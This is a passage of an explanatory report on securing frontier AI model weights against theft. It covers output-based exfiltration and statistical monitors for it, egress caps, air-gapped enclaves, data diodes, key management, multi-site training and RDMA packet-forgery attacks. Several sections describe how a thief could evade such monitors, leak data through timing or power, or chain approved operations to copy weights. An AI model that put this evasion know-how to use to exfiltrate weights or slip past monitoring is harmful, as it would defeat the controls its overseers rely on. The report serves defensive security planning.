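The estimate also assumes that the thief cannot reach the verifier or the log, choose the seeds, or predict which answers the verifier will sample. Busy commercial systems may also give a thief more room to hide data than a laboratory system does. When the researchers sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times, the answers split at about 5 percent of the points where they could have, compared with 0.2 percent for a Llama model on the researchers' own hardware.

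Even rare false alarms add up over many responses. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. In their first simulation, the thief knew the model's scores but not the seed. The rule missed this attack completely because the thief always chose highly ranked tokens, yet it raised an alarm in every matching series of 250 honest responses. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately left open how to combine evidence from many tokens, so this result counts more against the simple alarm than against their scoring method.

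Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues combine the evidence across responses instead. They first measure how often honest responses contain mismatches, including large ones that rounding rarely causes. A running score starts at 1, rises when mismatches are more common than expected, falls when they aren't, and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1 percent however long the monitor runs, if prompts and servers remain like those used for calibration. In simulations with four models, the monitor caught every attack by a thief who didn't have the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses.

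A thief who knows the seed can limit deviations to near-ties, where honest mismatches are also common. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one such attack sent 0.03 bits per token, and the monitor did not catch it within 250 responses. At that rate, our site would take almost 17 years to leak the 2 TB model and about one year to leak the 125 GB version. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only the 256-bit key, which would take about 8,400 tokens to leak, perhaps a few dozen answers.

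### Ways around a cap

A patient thief can eventually copy a whole model under any cap that lets some data through. Rinberg and colleagues argue that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable once the last piece arrives. This is a good answer when the thief is a commercial rival, but a weaker one when the danger lies in what the model can do. Anthropic introduced its 2025 protections because it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability keeps it after better models appear. The long intrusions that IAPS described would also leave enough time for several of the slower thefts in the table, so the extra time is useful mainly to an operator who is actively looking for intruders.

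Thieves can also avoid the network. Someone who takes ten minutes to carry a 2 TB drive out of the building moves data at an average of 27 gigabits per second. Under a strict cap, some drives will leave legitimately, because *Security Architecture*, another part of the SL5 draft, requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above an enclave's limit. Guards therefore can't treat every drive that leaves as a theft. Encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief doesn't also get the key.

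Capping outgoing bytes doesn't prevent distillation, because the answers take up so little space. A billion tokens at 17 bits each come to about 2 GB, roughly 1 percent of what our site sends in a day. Output verification doesn't help either, because the model really did produce every answer. OpenAI tightened its security after accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation on OpenAI's models, and The Decoder noted that DeepSeek had not commented. Keeping internal systems offline may protect OpenAI's weights, but it wouldn't stop anyone from collecting answers through the public service.

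Rinberg and colleagues recommend separate defenses against distillation, such as limiting how much each user can query the model and hiding the model's output probabilities. They also suggest that companies verify the identity of heavy users, because an attacker can get around a per-user limit by opening many accounts.

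## Designs for isolated clusters

An egress limit slows down a thief who has already broken in. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and outside networks, also makes it harder to break in. Two recent designs propose ways to isolate AI systems. The SL5 draft describes a whole research network cut off from the outside, and RAND's secure inference data center is a smaller facility that only answers queries.

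### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap stops stolen weights from leaving over the ordinary network, but it blocks the management network only if that network is isolated too. In NVIDIA's reference design, the customer's edge router receives routes to the management network, so an operator who unplugged only the main uplink could leave that path open. Covert channels remain even then, because an isolated server still draws power and emits radio waves, both of which could carry data out.

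Isolation also means that staff can't log in from home, vendors can't service equipment remotely, and software can't download its own updates. Nobody outside can query the model, which prevents distillation through a public service but also eliminates the income from that service.

A working cluster still exchanges things with the outside world, and each exchange needs its own check. The checks below come from Thiergart and colleagues.

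| What crosses | Direction | Main danger | Check in the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | In | Content that corrupts or manipulates a model | Separate staging area, automated screening, human review |
| Code and patches | In | Hidden malicious functions | Testing and a digital signature before code reaches the weights |
| New hardware and spare parts | In | Altered or counterfeit components | Inspection, for example with X-rays and electrical tests |
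| People | Both | Theft, sabotage, carelessness | Vetting, escorts, at least two authorized people present |
| Results | Out | Weights hidden among them | A hardware limit on speed; encrypted drives for larger transfers |

Training data is especially hard to check because there is so much of it. Suppose a developer brings in 15 trillion tokens of text, about 60 TB at 4 bytes per token. A person reading 300 tokens per minute without a break would need 95,000 years to get through it. In the SL5 draft, software therefore screens the data first, in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. The software quarantines anything it flags for human review and lets the rest through. If it flagged one token in 10,000, reviewers would still have to read 1.5 billion tokens, which would take one person about 42 years of full-time work. Thiergart and colleagues allow an organization to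 review only a sample. They also expect it to record which version of the detector screened each dataset, so it can rescreen old data when detectors improve.

### How malware has crossed air gaps

In 2008, the malware agent.btz got into classified US military networks that were separate from the internet. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the code had spread through both classified and unclassified systems of US Central Command. The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 and didn't begin to allow them again until early 2010. Lynn wrote that the code could send data to servers under foreign control, but he didn't say that any classified files had been sent.

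Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, physically damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but Stuxnet could spread on USB drives. Once inside, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Some of its components carried valid digital signatures because its makers had obtained signing keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies.

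Both attacks crossed the air gap on something people had a reason to carry. An AI cluster takes in far more than Natanz did, including new data, new code and a steady supply of replacement parts, so its operator should expect that a capable attacker will eventually get something inside. Stuxnet's signed components also show that designs relying on signed code are vulnerable if the signing keys are poorly protected.

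The two cases are less informative about the theft of weights, because a thief must also get the data out, which is harder than getting in. Stuxnet's known purpose was sabotage, which doesn't require extracting data, and neither case involved moving terabytes across an air gap.

### The SL5 network and its enclaves

Thiergart and colleagues propose two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet and no parts that the public can reach. Researchers work on it, and it runs less sensitive models. Encrypted links can extend it across several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. The isolation is then less complete than "air gap" suggests, because the cables between sites run through places the developer doesn't control.

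The inner layer consists of one or more Weight Enclaves, which hold the protected weights. Each enclave sits inside a single building, has no direct network connection to any other enclave, and contains only the software it needs. Two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold the highest internal clearance.

A researcher who wants to change the training code writes the new version in the outer network and can try it on a less sensitive model. When it works, the organization tests it for security and signs it by computing a short value, the signature, from the program and a secret key. The signed program then crosses into the enclave. Before running it, each accelerator checks the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered even one bit. The results come back through a link with a hardware speed limit.

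Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside the enclave, so researchers can't open a session and type commands there. Every line of code entered that way would bypass testing and signing. If a run stalls, engineers have to rely on diagnostic tools that the organization approved in advance.

A signature confirms who approved a program, but an attacker may be able to combine approved programs in harmful ways. For example, one operation might copy a block of memory and another might write a block of memory to a log. Both are harmless in normal use, but an intruder who controls the server could run them in sequence to write the weights to the log. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could refuse to run operations outside an approved order, or the developer could merge many small operations into larger ones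 and verify that these don't leak data, alone or together. Merging doesn't depend on the chip's manufacturer but could make more work for the developer. Their draft leaves open whether either remedy is practical for training, inference and interpretability research.

When a protected AI model does the research itself, it stays in the enclave, but the experiments it writes run outside in confined environments with limited privileges. This code doesn't have to pass the full human review. That saves time, but a good deal of unreviewed, machine-written code would run one layer away from the weights.

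The draft also doesn't yet specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression when several secure areas share them.

### Data diodes and RAND's design

A data diode enforces one-way traffic in hardware. In a common version, an optical fiber has only a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. Software can't reverse the flow because there is no hardware to send data back. A firewall, by contrast, is a program that an attacker may be able to reconfigure. Owl Cyber Defense, which sells data diodes, says in *Secure Data Sharing Over High Threat Networks* that US government guidelines require a hardware-enforced one-way device for any traffic between a secure network and a high-threat one.

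Okhravi, Sheldon and Haines, in *Data Diodes in Support of Trustworthy Cyber Infrastructure*, stress that operators need to understand what diodes don't protect against. A diode doesn't filter content, so one that points inward will admit malware, and one that points outward will carry weights as readily as log files. Diodes also break ordinary network protocols, in which the receiver confirms each delivery and the sender resends lost data. A sender behind a diode gets no confirmations, so it has to send extra data from the start to make up for possible losses.

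RAND's design for a secure inference data center divides the facility into strictly separated parts, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for the messages between them. A formal proof covers every possible input, including those that testing would miss.

A simplified example shows how such parts could handle one query. The message format and number of partitions are illustrative and do not come from RAND.

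1. The user's question arrives in an intake partition, where software converts it to plain text of a fixed maximum length, with no attachments.
2. An inward diode carries the text toward the partition that holds the model. Nothing can come back along this path.
3. A small verified checker receives the text and discards anything in the wrong format. Because its designers have proved how it handles every input, a malformed message can't take control of it.
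4. The model computes an answer. Its software is fixed, and the weights stay where they are.
5. A second checker puts the answer into a standard format, and an outward diode carries it to the partition from which the user collects it.

The two diodes form a loop, so a center built this way is not strictly air-gapped. An attacker with an account can still send questions and read answers, but every message has to pass a checkpoint that does only one job. The attacker loses the two-way communication between machines that intruders often rely on to probe a server, watch how it reacts and adjust.

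An answer could still contain stolen data, so the outward path would need the limits or checks that apply to any public service. A compromised server could also leak data through timing, by delaying some messages slightly to send a 1 and leaving others on schedule to send a 0. At 1,000 messages per second and one bit per message, a 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second, while the 2 TB reference model would take about 500 years. An operator can block this by holding all messages and releasing them at fixed intervals.

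*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway device meant to erase hidden signals, including data concealed in the headers of network messages. The device is intended to let an outside inspector check what a cluster is running without either side having to trust a processor the other controls. The same approach might also help protect weights, but the gateway covers only the wires that pass through it, so it would not stop a signal in the power supply.

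RAND's method extends from the initial concept to the circuits, because a proof about a protocol gives little assurance if the chip doesn't follow it. RAND keeps features to a minimum and reserves formal methods for the components that need the most assurance. In practice, the proofs would cover the checkpoints but not most of the software that runs the model. They also depend on the specification being correct, and they don't protect against a bribed technician.

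### Serving a finished model and training a new one

A facility that serves a finished model needs little from outside. A long query of 10,000 tokens is about 21 kilobytes at 17 bits per token, compared with 60 TB for the training data in the earlier example. The software can stay the same for months, so reviewers have time to examine it thoroughly. Comer and Young compare their stripped-down data center to a factory, and the comparison fits serving well because the same process repeats with different inputs.

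Training involves constant changes to code, data and settings, and some faults appear only when thousands of accelerators run together. To keep this work feasible, the SL5 draft moves as much of it as possible outside the enclaves.

A secure serving center also protects only its own copy of a model, so RAND's design adds little protection against theft unless the developer guards the training cluster to a similar standard. The design would still protect users' queries and make it harder to tamper with the model's answers.

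Governments already use isolated AI systems. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent 18 months setting up OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud cut off from the internet. The model was static, so it could read the agencies' files but didn't learn from them. In 2025, Google made its Gemini models available on air-gapped servers that customers keep on their premises. In ExecutiveBiz's *Cloudera's Rob Gilman on Private AI, Airgapped Environments*, Gilman, who handles the US Department of War's account at the software company Cloudera, says intelligence teams run language-processing models on classified data in air-gapped systems. He argues isolation speeds adoption because agencies can use AI without letting sensitive data out. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the argument makes sense for customers who couldn't use an ordinary cloud service.

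These systems show that a large language model can run without an internet connection. None of them is an example of frontier training, and their main purpose is to keep the customer's secrets from leaking. For the developer, each installation places another copy of the model weights in a building that someone else runs.

### Whether developers would accept isolation

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to start preparing now because buildings and chips have long lead times. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a developer who approaches a manufacturer after an accelerator's design is complete cannot influence the accelerator's security features. They list the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question even for developers who start early. Lower security levels are much quicker to reach. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls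 that an organization should be able to introduce step by step within six to 12 months.

Some critics doubt that any developer will accept SL5. They think the isolation requirement alone would make companies refuse, and they expect companies to adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent. A few also doubt that any set of measures could protect a file in daily use against a state's top-priority effort for two years.

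In her 2025 talk, Thiergart acknowledged that the strict compartmentalization typical of government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center. She also asked whether inference could continue at all under SL5. The later draft addresses some of these concerns by letting city offices join the isolated network, allowing experiments outside the enclaves, and continuing inference for internal use. But the encrypted links and unreviewed experiments that make the rules tolerable also give attackers more opportunities.

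Protecting ideas as well as weights would restrict staff further. RAND expects that its two highest levels of protection for algorithmic insights might require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. A researcher who can't discuss a result with colleagues on another project will probably work more slowly, even if the computers are as fast as before.

Thiergart gave no figures for the lost productivity, but a simple example shows how delays would build up. Suppose engineers need 20 successive code changes to fix a fault that appears only at full scale, and each attempt takes two hours. They finish in one working week. If testing and signing add a working day to each change, the same fix takes five weeks. Faster signing or better tests outside the enclave would shorten this a great deal, so the delay depends heavily on how well the developer runs the process.

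A developer that isolates its research while its rivals don't could lose its lead. Thiergart says that AI companies have to keep a competitive pace, and that reaching SL5 will take a joint effort by the industry and the government. She suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to developers that reach a high security level. Nevo's proposed national program would fund some of the work on hardware, software, staff vetting and facilities.

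RAND avoids most of this dispute by recommending its inference center only for special uses, whose users can tolerate delays and fixed software. This is the best-supported position at present, because government customers already accept isolation for serving. For training, the critics object mainly to working under SL5, while the task force is asking developers to prepare for it. Preparation makes sense even for a developer that doesn't want to isolate its research today, but the money is wasted if its researchers later refuse to work in isolation. A developer could test this fairly cheaply by putting one research team under the enclave rules for a few months and recording how long each code change takes to reach the cluster.

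## Encryption, keys and links between sites

Even in an isolated facility, model weights move between storage and accelerators, and sometimes between buildings. Encryption protects them in transit by turning them into ciphertext, which looks like random data to anyone without the key. The operator can then focus on guarding a few 256-bit keys, which is easier than guarding terabytes of data in many places.

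### From storage to accelerator

When a server loads the 2 TB reference model, the file moves from shared storage across the storage network into the server's main memory. It then goes to the accelerators, which keep it in high-bandwidth memory and feed its weights to their compute cores. The table shows where along this path a thief could read the model.

| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | SL5 draft |
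|---|---|---|
| Shared storage | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Storage network | Encrypted, if the operator turns this on | Encrypted |
| Server's main memory | Plain | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Plain | Plain, but closed to the server |
| Links between accelerators | Usually plain | Encrypted |
| Compute cores | Plain | Plain, with tamper protection |

An ordinary server decrypts the weights in its main memory, where anyone who controls the operating system can read them. Thiergart and colleagues propose decrypting them on the accelerator instead. The accelerator must block the server's access to accelerator memory before it decrypts anything, and when it writes a checkpoint, it must finish encrypting before it restores that access.

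### Keys that lock other keys

Large operators commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weight file and a master key encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. The operator stores the wrapped data key next to the file. To open the file, a machine sends the wrapped key to a key service, which unwraps it with the master key and returns the data key.

The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally and doesn't release them in readable form. Someone who breaks into the key service may be able to make the HSM unwrap data keys while they have access, but can't extract the master key. The US government standard FIPS 140-3 defines four security levels for such devices. Level 3 requires, among other things, that a device erase its secret keys when someone opens its cover.

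Stolen ciphertext is useless without the key. A machine testing a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try every possible 256-bit key. Attackers therefore look for the key itself, which many systems make easy to find. If an administrator keeps the master key in a configuration file on the same storage system as the encrypted data, an attacker who breaks into that system gets both. Ideally, the people who run the storage have no authority to request keys, and the people who run the key service have no access to the files.

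The key service also has to decide which machines may have a data key. A password is a weak test, because an intruder on the server can read it. Attestation, meaning signed evidence of what a machine is running, is stronger:

1. As the machine starts, its root of trust records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware and software.
2. The machine asks for a key, and the key service replies with a fresh random number.
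3. The machine's security hardware signs the fingerprints together with that number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list. The random number shows that the evidence is new and not a recording.
5. The HSM unwraps the data key and encrypts it again so that only this machine can read it.

For the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to provide this evidence, using an identity key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The accelerator also needs key storage that the server can't read. Attestation shows which software is running, but the approved software may still have a flaw that an intruder can exploit after the key arrives.

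### Two approvals, rotation and revocation

Thiergart and colleagues extend their two-person rule from the weights to the keys. They suggest enforcing it with approval software or by splitting the key. To split the key 1011, for example, a program could give the first person a random share, such as 0110, and the second person 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way recovers 1011, but either share alone reveals nothing about the key.

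Two people can't approve every key release in a cluster where hardware fails daily and jobs restart automatically. A workable rule would have them approve the list of permitted software, any change to the master key and any export of weights, and let attestation authorize routine releases. Changes to the software list need close scrutiny, because an attacker who can add an entry to it will receive keys automatically.

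Operators rotate keys regularly to limit how much data any one key can expose. Envelope encryption makes rotating the master key quick. With 1,000 checkpoints of 2 TB each, the HSM has to rewrap only tens of kilobytes of data keys, and the 2 petabytes of files stay unchanged. Rotating a data key is slower because the operator has to re-encrypt the whole file.

Revocation means withdrawing access, for example by refusing keys to a server that fails attestation or to an employee who has left. The operator can also destroy every copy of a key, which makes the files it protects permanently unreadable, even in stolen copies. Rotating the master key doesn't by itself protect a copy that was stolen earlier, because the thief probably took the file's wrapped data key too, and the old master key can still unwrap it. The operator therefore has to destroy old master keys once they are no longer needed.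 None of this helps if the thief already has the unwrapped data key or the unencrypted weights.

### Weights in use

Accelerators have to compute on the actual numbers, so the weights are unencrypted during use. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist but are far too slow for a frontier model. The practical alternative is confidential computing, which runs the work in a protected part of the hardware that the operating system can't read. Guo and Tomlinson write that data in use then "remains encrypted and isolated", even from the data center's operators, though "isolated" is more accurate than "encrypted". Thiergart and colleagues state that sensitive data must be unencrypted during computation, and they want tamper protection wherever that happens, possibly including circuits that erase the data when they detect an attack.

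Current products protect less than this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory, so a flaw in that processor can expose the weights. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. A research design called Ascend-CC does not require trusting the main processor, which suggests that the SL5 requirement is achievable, but not that anyone will sell such a chip by 2028.

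Model weights can also stay in an accelerator's memory after a job ends. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if the system doesn't properly clear that memory, the next customer on shared hardware may be able to read what remains.

### Training across several sites

In October 2025, Microsoft opened an AI data center in Atlanta and linked it to a sister site in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. The two sites, both called Fairwater, are meant to train a single model together. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that the work now has to be spread across sites because no one place offers enough land and power. The company plans to connect more sites across the United States.

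The link is a dedicated network called the AI WAN (wide area network). Microsoft says it has 120,000 miles of fiber, some newly laid and some bought years earlier. GPUs within a site connect at 800 gigabits per second, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Microsoft's Scott Guthrie said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that another data center under construction near the Atlanta site would join it on a "one petabit network", which could move 2 TB in 16 milliseconds. Microsoft hasn't given a speed for the long link to Wisconsin. Light in glass fiber takes about 5.6 milliseconds to travel 700 miles, so a round trip takes at least 11 milliseconds, however much capacity Microsoft adds.

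Google has kept its sites closer together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes three around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away. Shorter links are faster and leave less cable to guard.

Microsoft also connects its GPU clusters to its ordinary cloud regions over private links, which is convenient for customers but means the clusters are not air-gapped. Guo and Tomlinson use the AI WAN as their example of multi-site training and warn that attackers could intercept traffic between sites or secretly insert themselves into the connection and alter the data. Dedicated fiber reduces the number of outsiders with equipment on the line, but an operator cannot continuously watch all 700 miles of cable.

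### Encrypting the link

Operators can encrypt traffic at the link layer, where devices handle the frames that travel along a cable. MACsec, the usual standard for Ethernet, encrypts each frame at one end of a link, and the device at the other end decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. This adds at most 32 bytes per frame, about 2 percent for an ordinary frame of 1,500 bytes. Dedicated circuits can keep up with fast links, so encryption needn't slow training much. But MACsec protects only one link at a time, so the data is unencrypted inside every device where a link ends.

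Microsoft has offered MACsec on the private lines that connect large customers to its cloud, and the customers manage the keys. Microsoft doesn't mention encryption in either of its accounts of the AI WAN. This is weak evidence about whether it encrypts that network, since operators have little reason to publish such details.

Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, wherever a link leaves an SL5 site. The second encrypts the output of the first, so an eavesdropper who knows a flaw in one product must still break the other's encryption. Matching devices at the far end remove the two layers in reverse order. The requirement follows an NSA rule for commercial products that protect classified data.

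If each product independently had a 10 percent chance of an exploitable flaw, the chance that both had one would be 1 percent. Real products are less independent, because two companies may buy the same chip or use the same cryptographic software. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, which doesn't exclude shared components. An operator who wants the full benefit should ask both suppliers which chips and cryptographic software their products use.

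The encryptors also need at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3 validation. The draft leaves open whether that is enough against a state attacker, or whether operators need the stricter devices that the NSA certifies for government use, which private companies generally can't buy.

Encryption also makes links less reliable, because a secure encryptor should block traffic when it fails. Each link has two encryptors at each end, and all four must work for traffic to pass. If each works 99.9 percent of the time and they fail independently, the link works 99.6 percent of the time and is down for about 35 hours per year. Spare devices would reduce this downtime, but the draft does not yet specify how to arrange them.

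### Speed against secrecy

The two-encryptor rule covers only the outer SL5 network. Weight Enclaves are not allowed any direct link, even an encrypted one, so large transfers between them must be carried on physical drives. This conflicts with multi-site training. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different data. After every training step, the sites exchange and average the changes they have computed, which take up as much space as the weights. For the reference model that is 2 TB, which takes 16 seconds to send at 1 terabit per second. Under a cap of 10 megabits per second, one exchange takes 18.5 days, so a 100-day run would have time for only five.

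DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training) reduces the number of exchanges. Each site trains alone for H steps, and then the sites compare how far their weights have moved:

Δ = average over all sites of (θ_old − θ_site)

Here θ_old is the weights all sites started from, and θ_site is one site's weights at the end of the round. An "outer" optimizer uses Δ to update the shared weights, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site continues from the result. The total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which avoids a single large burst of traffic.

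Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), at Google, took this further in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided a model into 24 fragments and synchronized each one every 24 steps, so one fragment was exchanged at every step while training continued. They report needing roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training. This reduction is larger than the 24-fold cut in total traffic, probably in part because a transfer can take two steps and no longer has to fit into a pause. Quality hardly changed, with a 5-billion-parameter model averaging 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

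The largest model in these comparisons had 9 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the reference model. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with ordinary training as models grew. That is encouraging, but a trillion parameters is a long way to extrapolate. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) relaxes the exchange in another way, by letting sites mix their weights approximately so that their copies need not match exactly. In its experiments, the chips stayed much busier, and training progress ranged from comparable to DiLoCo's to nearly identical.

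The next table shows what remains to be closed for the reference model, assuming that a training step takes 10 seconds.

| Exchange | Speed each site needs | Multiple of a 10-megabit cap |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at every step | 1.6 terabits per second | 160,000 |
| Each fragment every 24 steps | 67 gigabits per second | 6,700 |
| The same, at 4 bits per parameter | 17 gigabits per second | 1,700 |
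| Everything once per day | 185 megabits per second | 19 |
| Once per day, at 4 bits per parameter | 46 megabits per second | 5 |

Low-communication training solves the engineering problem, since an operator can buy a link of 67 gigabits per second, but it does much less for security. A thief needs to copy the model only once, and with these settings each site sends out as much data as the whole model contains every 24 steps, or every four minutes. In the Google system, the sites send pieces of the weights, so someone who could read the link would soon have a complete model. Using a bigger model doesn't help, because the amount of data exchanged grows with the size of the model.

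Capping traffic between sites slows theft of a model but also limits training across those sites. A training method would ease this conflict if its messages were much smaller than the smallest useful copy of the model. If sites could train well by exchanging updates a thousandth of that size once a day, a cap that just allowed those updates would mean a thief needed nearly three years to copy the model out. Sending full-sized updates less often also helps, but only in proportion to how long the sites can train between exchanges.

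The Google design also conflicts with the draft SL5 rules for accelerators. After each step, it copies the updated model into the server's main memory so that the accelerators can keep working. A central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors, holds another full set of weights. Under the draft rules, neither machine could hold unencrypted weights. A developer would have to move this work into protected hardware, and nobody has reported how much that would slow training.

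Loosely connected sites have a clear advantage in defending against sabotage. Douillard and colleagues simulated frequent failures across 1.2 million chips. The chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work when training was divided among eight independent groups, compared with 58 percent in an ordinary run that could drop broken machines. Cutting the cable to one site would similarly stop only that site's contribution. But the simulation covered only breakdowns, and an attacker who controls a site can keep it running and send harmful updates, which the synchronizer would blend into the model all sites share.

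Whether developers need drives depends on how far they can trust the encryptors. A thief who pushes weights into an encrypted link between two enclaves only delivers them, still encrypted, to another guarded building. If the encryptors hold, a fast link turns the two enclaves into one large enclave with more entry points, but if a state can break them, it can collect the whole model within minutes. Thiergart and colleagues have asked for evidence that would settle whether the encryptors can be trusted. Their caution makes sense for the few models that would justify a billion-dollar operation to steal them. For most other training, using two well-chosen encryptors is probably better than giving up the second site.

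### Daily exchange by drive

Thiergart and colleagues suggest one speculative way to train across enclaves without a link between them. The sites would do reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from scores, and would exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives. Reinforcement learning is a reasonable candidate because much of the work is generating attempts, which each site can do alone with its current copy of the model.

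A courier can carry enough data, but the delay between exchanges is a problem. The reference model's update fits on a single 3.84 TB drive, and a courier who takes it from Wisconsin to Atlanta in 12 hours averages 370 megabits per second. At 10 seconds per step, however, each site would take 8,640 steps between exchanges, 360 times as many as in Google's experiments. Reinforcement learning steps often take longer than 10 seconds, which would reduce the number, but the sites' copies of the model might still drift so far apart that averaging them no longer produces a good model.

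Envelope encryption works well for updates sent by courier. The sending enclave encrypts each day's update with a new data key and wraps that key so that only the receiving site's HSM can open it. A stolen drive is useless without access to that HSM. The receiving site must still check the sender's signature and treat the drive as a possible carrier of malware, as Natanz should have done. A valid signature would prove that the update came from the sending enclave, but not that the enclave was free of intruders at the time.

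## Laboratory attacks on cluster networks

Operators can encrypt everything that leaves a site, but machines inside a typical cluster exchange weights and partial results unencrypted. Since about 2019, researchers have attacked this kind of network in laboratories and shown what an intruder on one machine could do to other machines in the cluster.

### A network for trusted neighbors

On an ordinary network, the operating system decides which program may use which connection and copies each message into that program's memory. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this work becomes a bottleneck for training, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) avoids the bottleneck by giving the network card direct access to memory. An extension called GPUDirect lets the card reach GPU memory too. Clusters run RDMA either over InfiniBand, a dedicated type of network,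 or over Ethernet, where the protocol is called RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet).

RDMA comes from scientific supercomputing, where operators usually trusted every machine on the network. A network card that bypasses the operating system also bypasses its access controls, a problem that *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) still lists for current versions of RDMA over Ethernet. RDMA uses memory keys instead of those controls. A program registers a region of memory, receives a key for it and passes the key to the programs it communicates with. Any machine that presents the right key and address over a valid connection can then read or change that memory.

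*A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) showed that attackers could guess these keys, and argued that vendors usually put speed and cost ahead of security. The target machine's software takes no part in a remote read, so it keeps no record of one. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* called such accesses "unauditable".

Firewalls can't easily inspect all the traffic in a large cluster, because doing so in NVIDIA's largest published plan would take roughly one 400-gigabit firewall for each of its 9,216 GPUs. Standard tools can read RoCE packets, so an operator could use them to inspect a small sample.

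### Forged packets

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021), the first systematic study, came from ETH Zurich and found that InfiniBand's security mechanisms failed against attackers in the network and on the connected machines. Taranov (2021) summarized the work as ten vulnerabilities and six implemented attacks, which included forging packets, reading memory without permission and blocking service. The forging tool needed administrator rights and worked on RoCE but not on InfiniBand.

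A year later, much the same group removed both in *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumed that the attacker was either an ordinary user with a login on the victim's machine, sharing its network card, or an administrator of another machine on the same network. Neither could eavesdrop, so each had to guess the values a forged packet needs.

| Value in the packet | Length | Why an attacker could find it |
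|---|---|---|
| Connection number | 24 bits | Cards assigned numbers in sequence, starting from a low value after each restart |
| Packet sequence number | 24 bits | An attacker could try all 16.8 million values in 1.6 seconds |
| Memory key (for direct reads and writes) | 32 bits | Some cards gave out the same first key after every restart |
| Memory address (for direct reads and writes) | 64 bits | One common storage library used a fixed address by default |

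The researchers tested 31 cards of five models from Mellanox (now part of NVIDIA) and Broadcom, and all of them assigned connection numbers in predictable sequences. The cards also let two users open connections to the same destination. RDMA packets on these connections don't include the sender's connection number, so the receiving card couldn't tell the attacker's packets from the victim's.

This method let an ordinary user overwrite any block on a remote disk, regardless of file permissions. The attack worked against the two most popular programs for RDMA storage, though the Linux version dropped its connection after a single forged packet, which an alert operator might notice.

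The second attacker could also slow a victim's connection. RDMA cards reduce their speed when they receive a notice that the network is congested, and they could not verify that a notice was genuine. After the researchers sent 10 million forged notices in 20 seconds, the victim's connection fell from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. In training, thousands of accelerators wait for each other's results, so one connection that slow could hold up the whole job.

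A third attack forged requests to disconnect. Each request requires two secret 32-bit keys, but the Linux software generated keys that usually differed by a single bit. Finding both took about 2³⁵ guesses (just under an hour at 10 million per second) instead of 2⁶⁴.

IPsec, a standard way of encrypting internet traffic, stopped the remote administrator from forging packets but not from forging disconnections. It gave no protection against the local user, because users who share a network card also share its encrypted channel. IPsec is also unavailable on native InfiniBand.

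Vendors have made modest changes. Some told the researchers about an existing Linux feature that limits how many connections each user can open, but few administrators knew of it. Drivers and firmware can randomize the guessable numbers, but adding the sender's connection number requires a new packet format. The exact times were measured on cards from 2022 or earlier, but the underlying weakness remains wherever operators run standard RoCE, which still has no encryption of its own.

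### Noisy neighbors and leaking links

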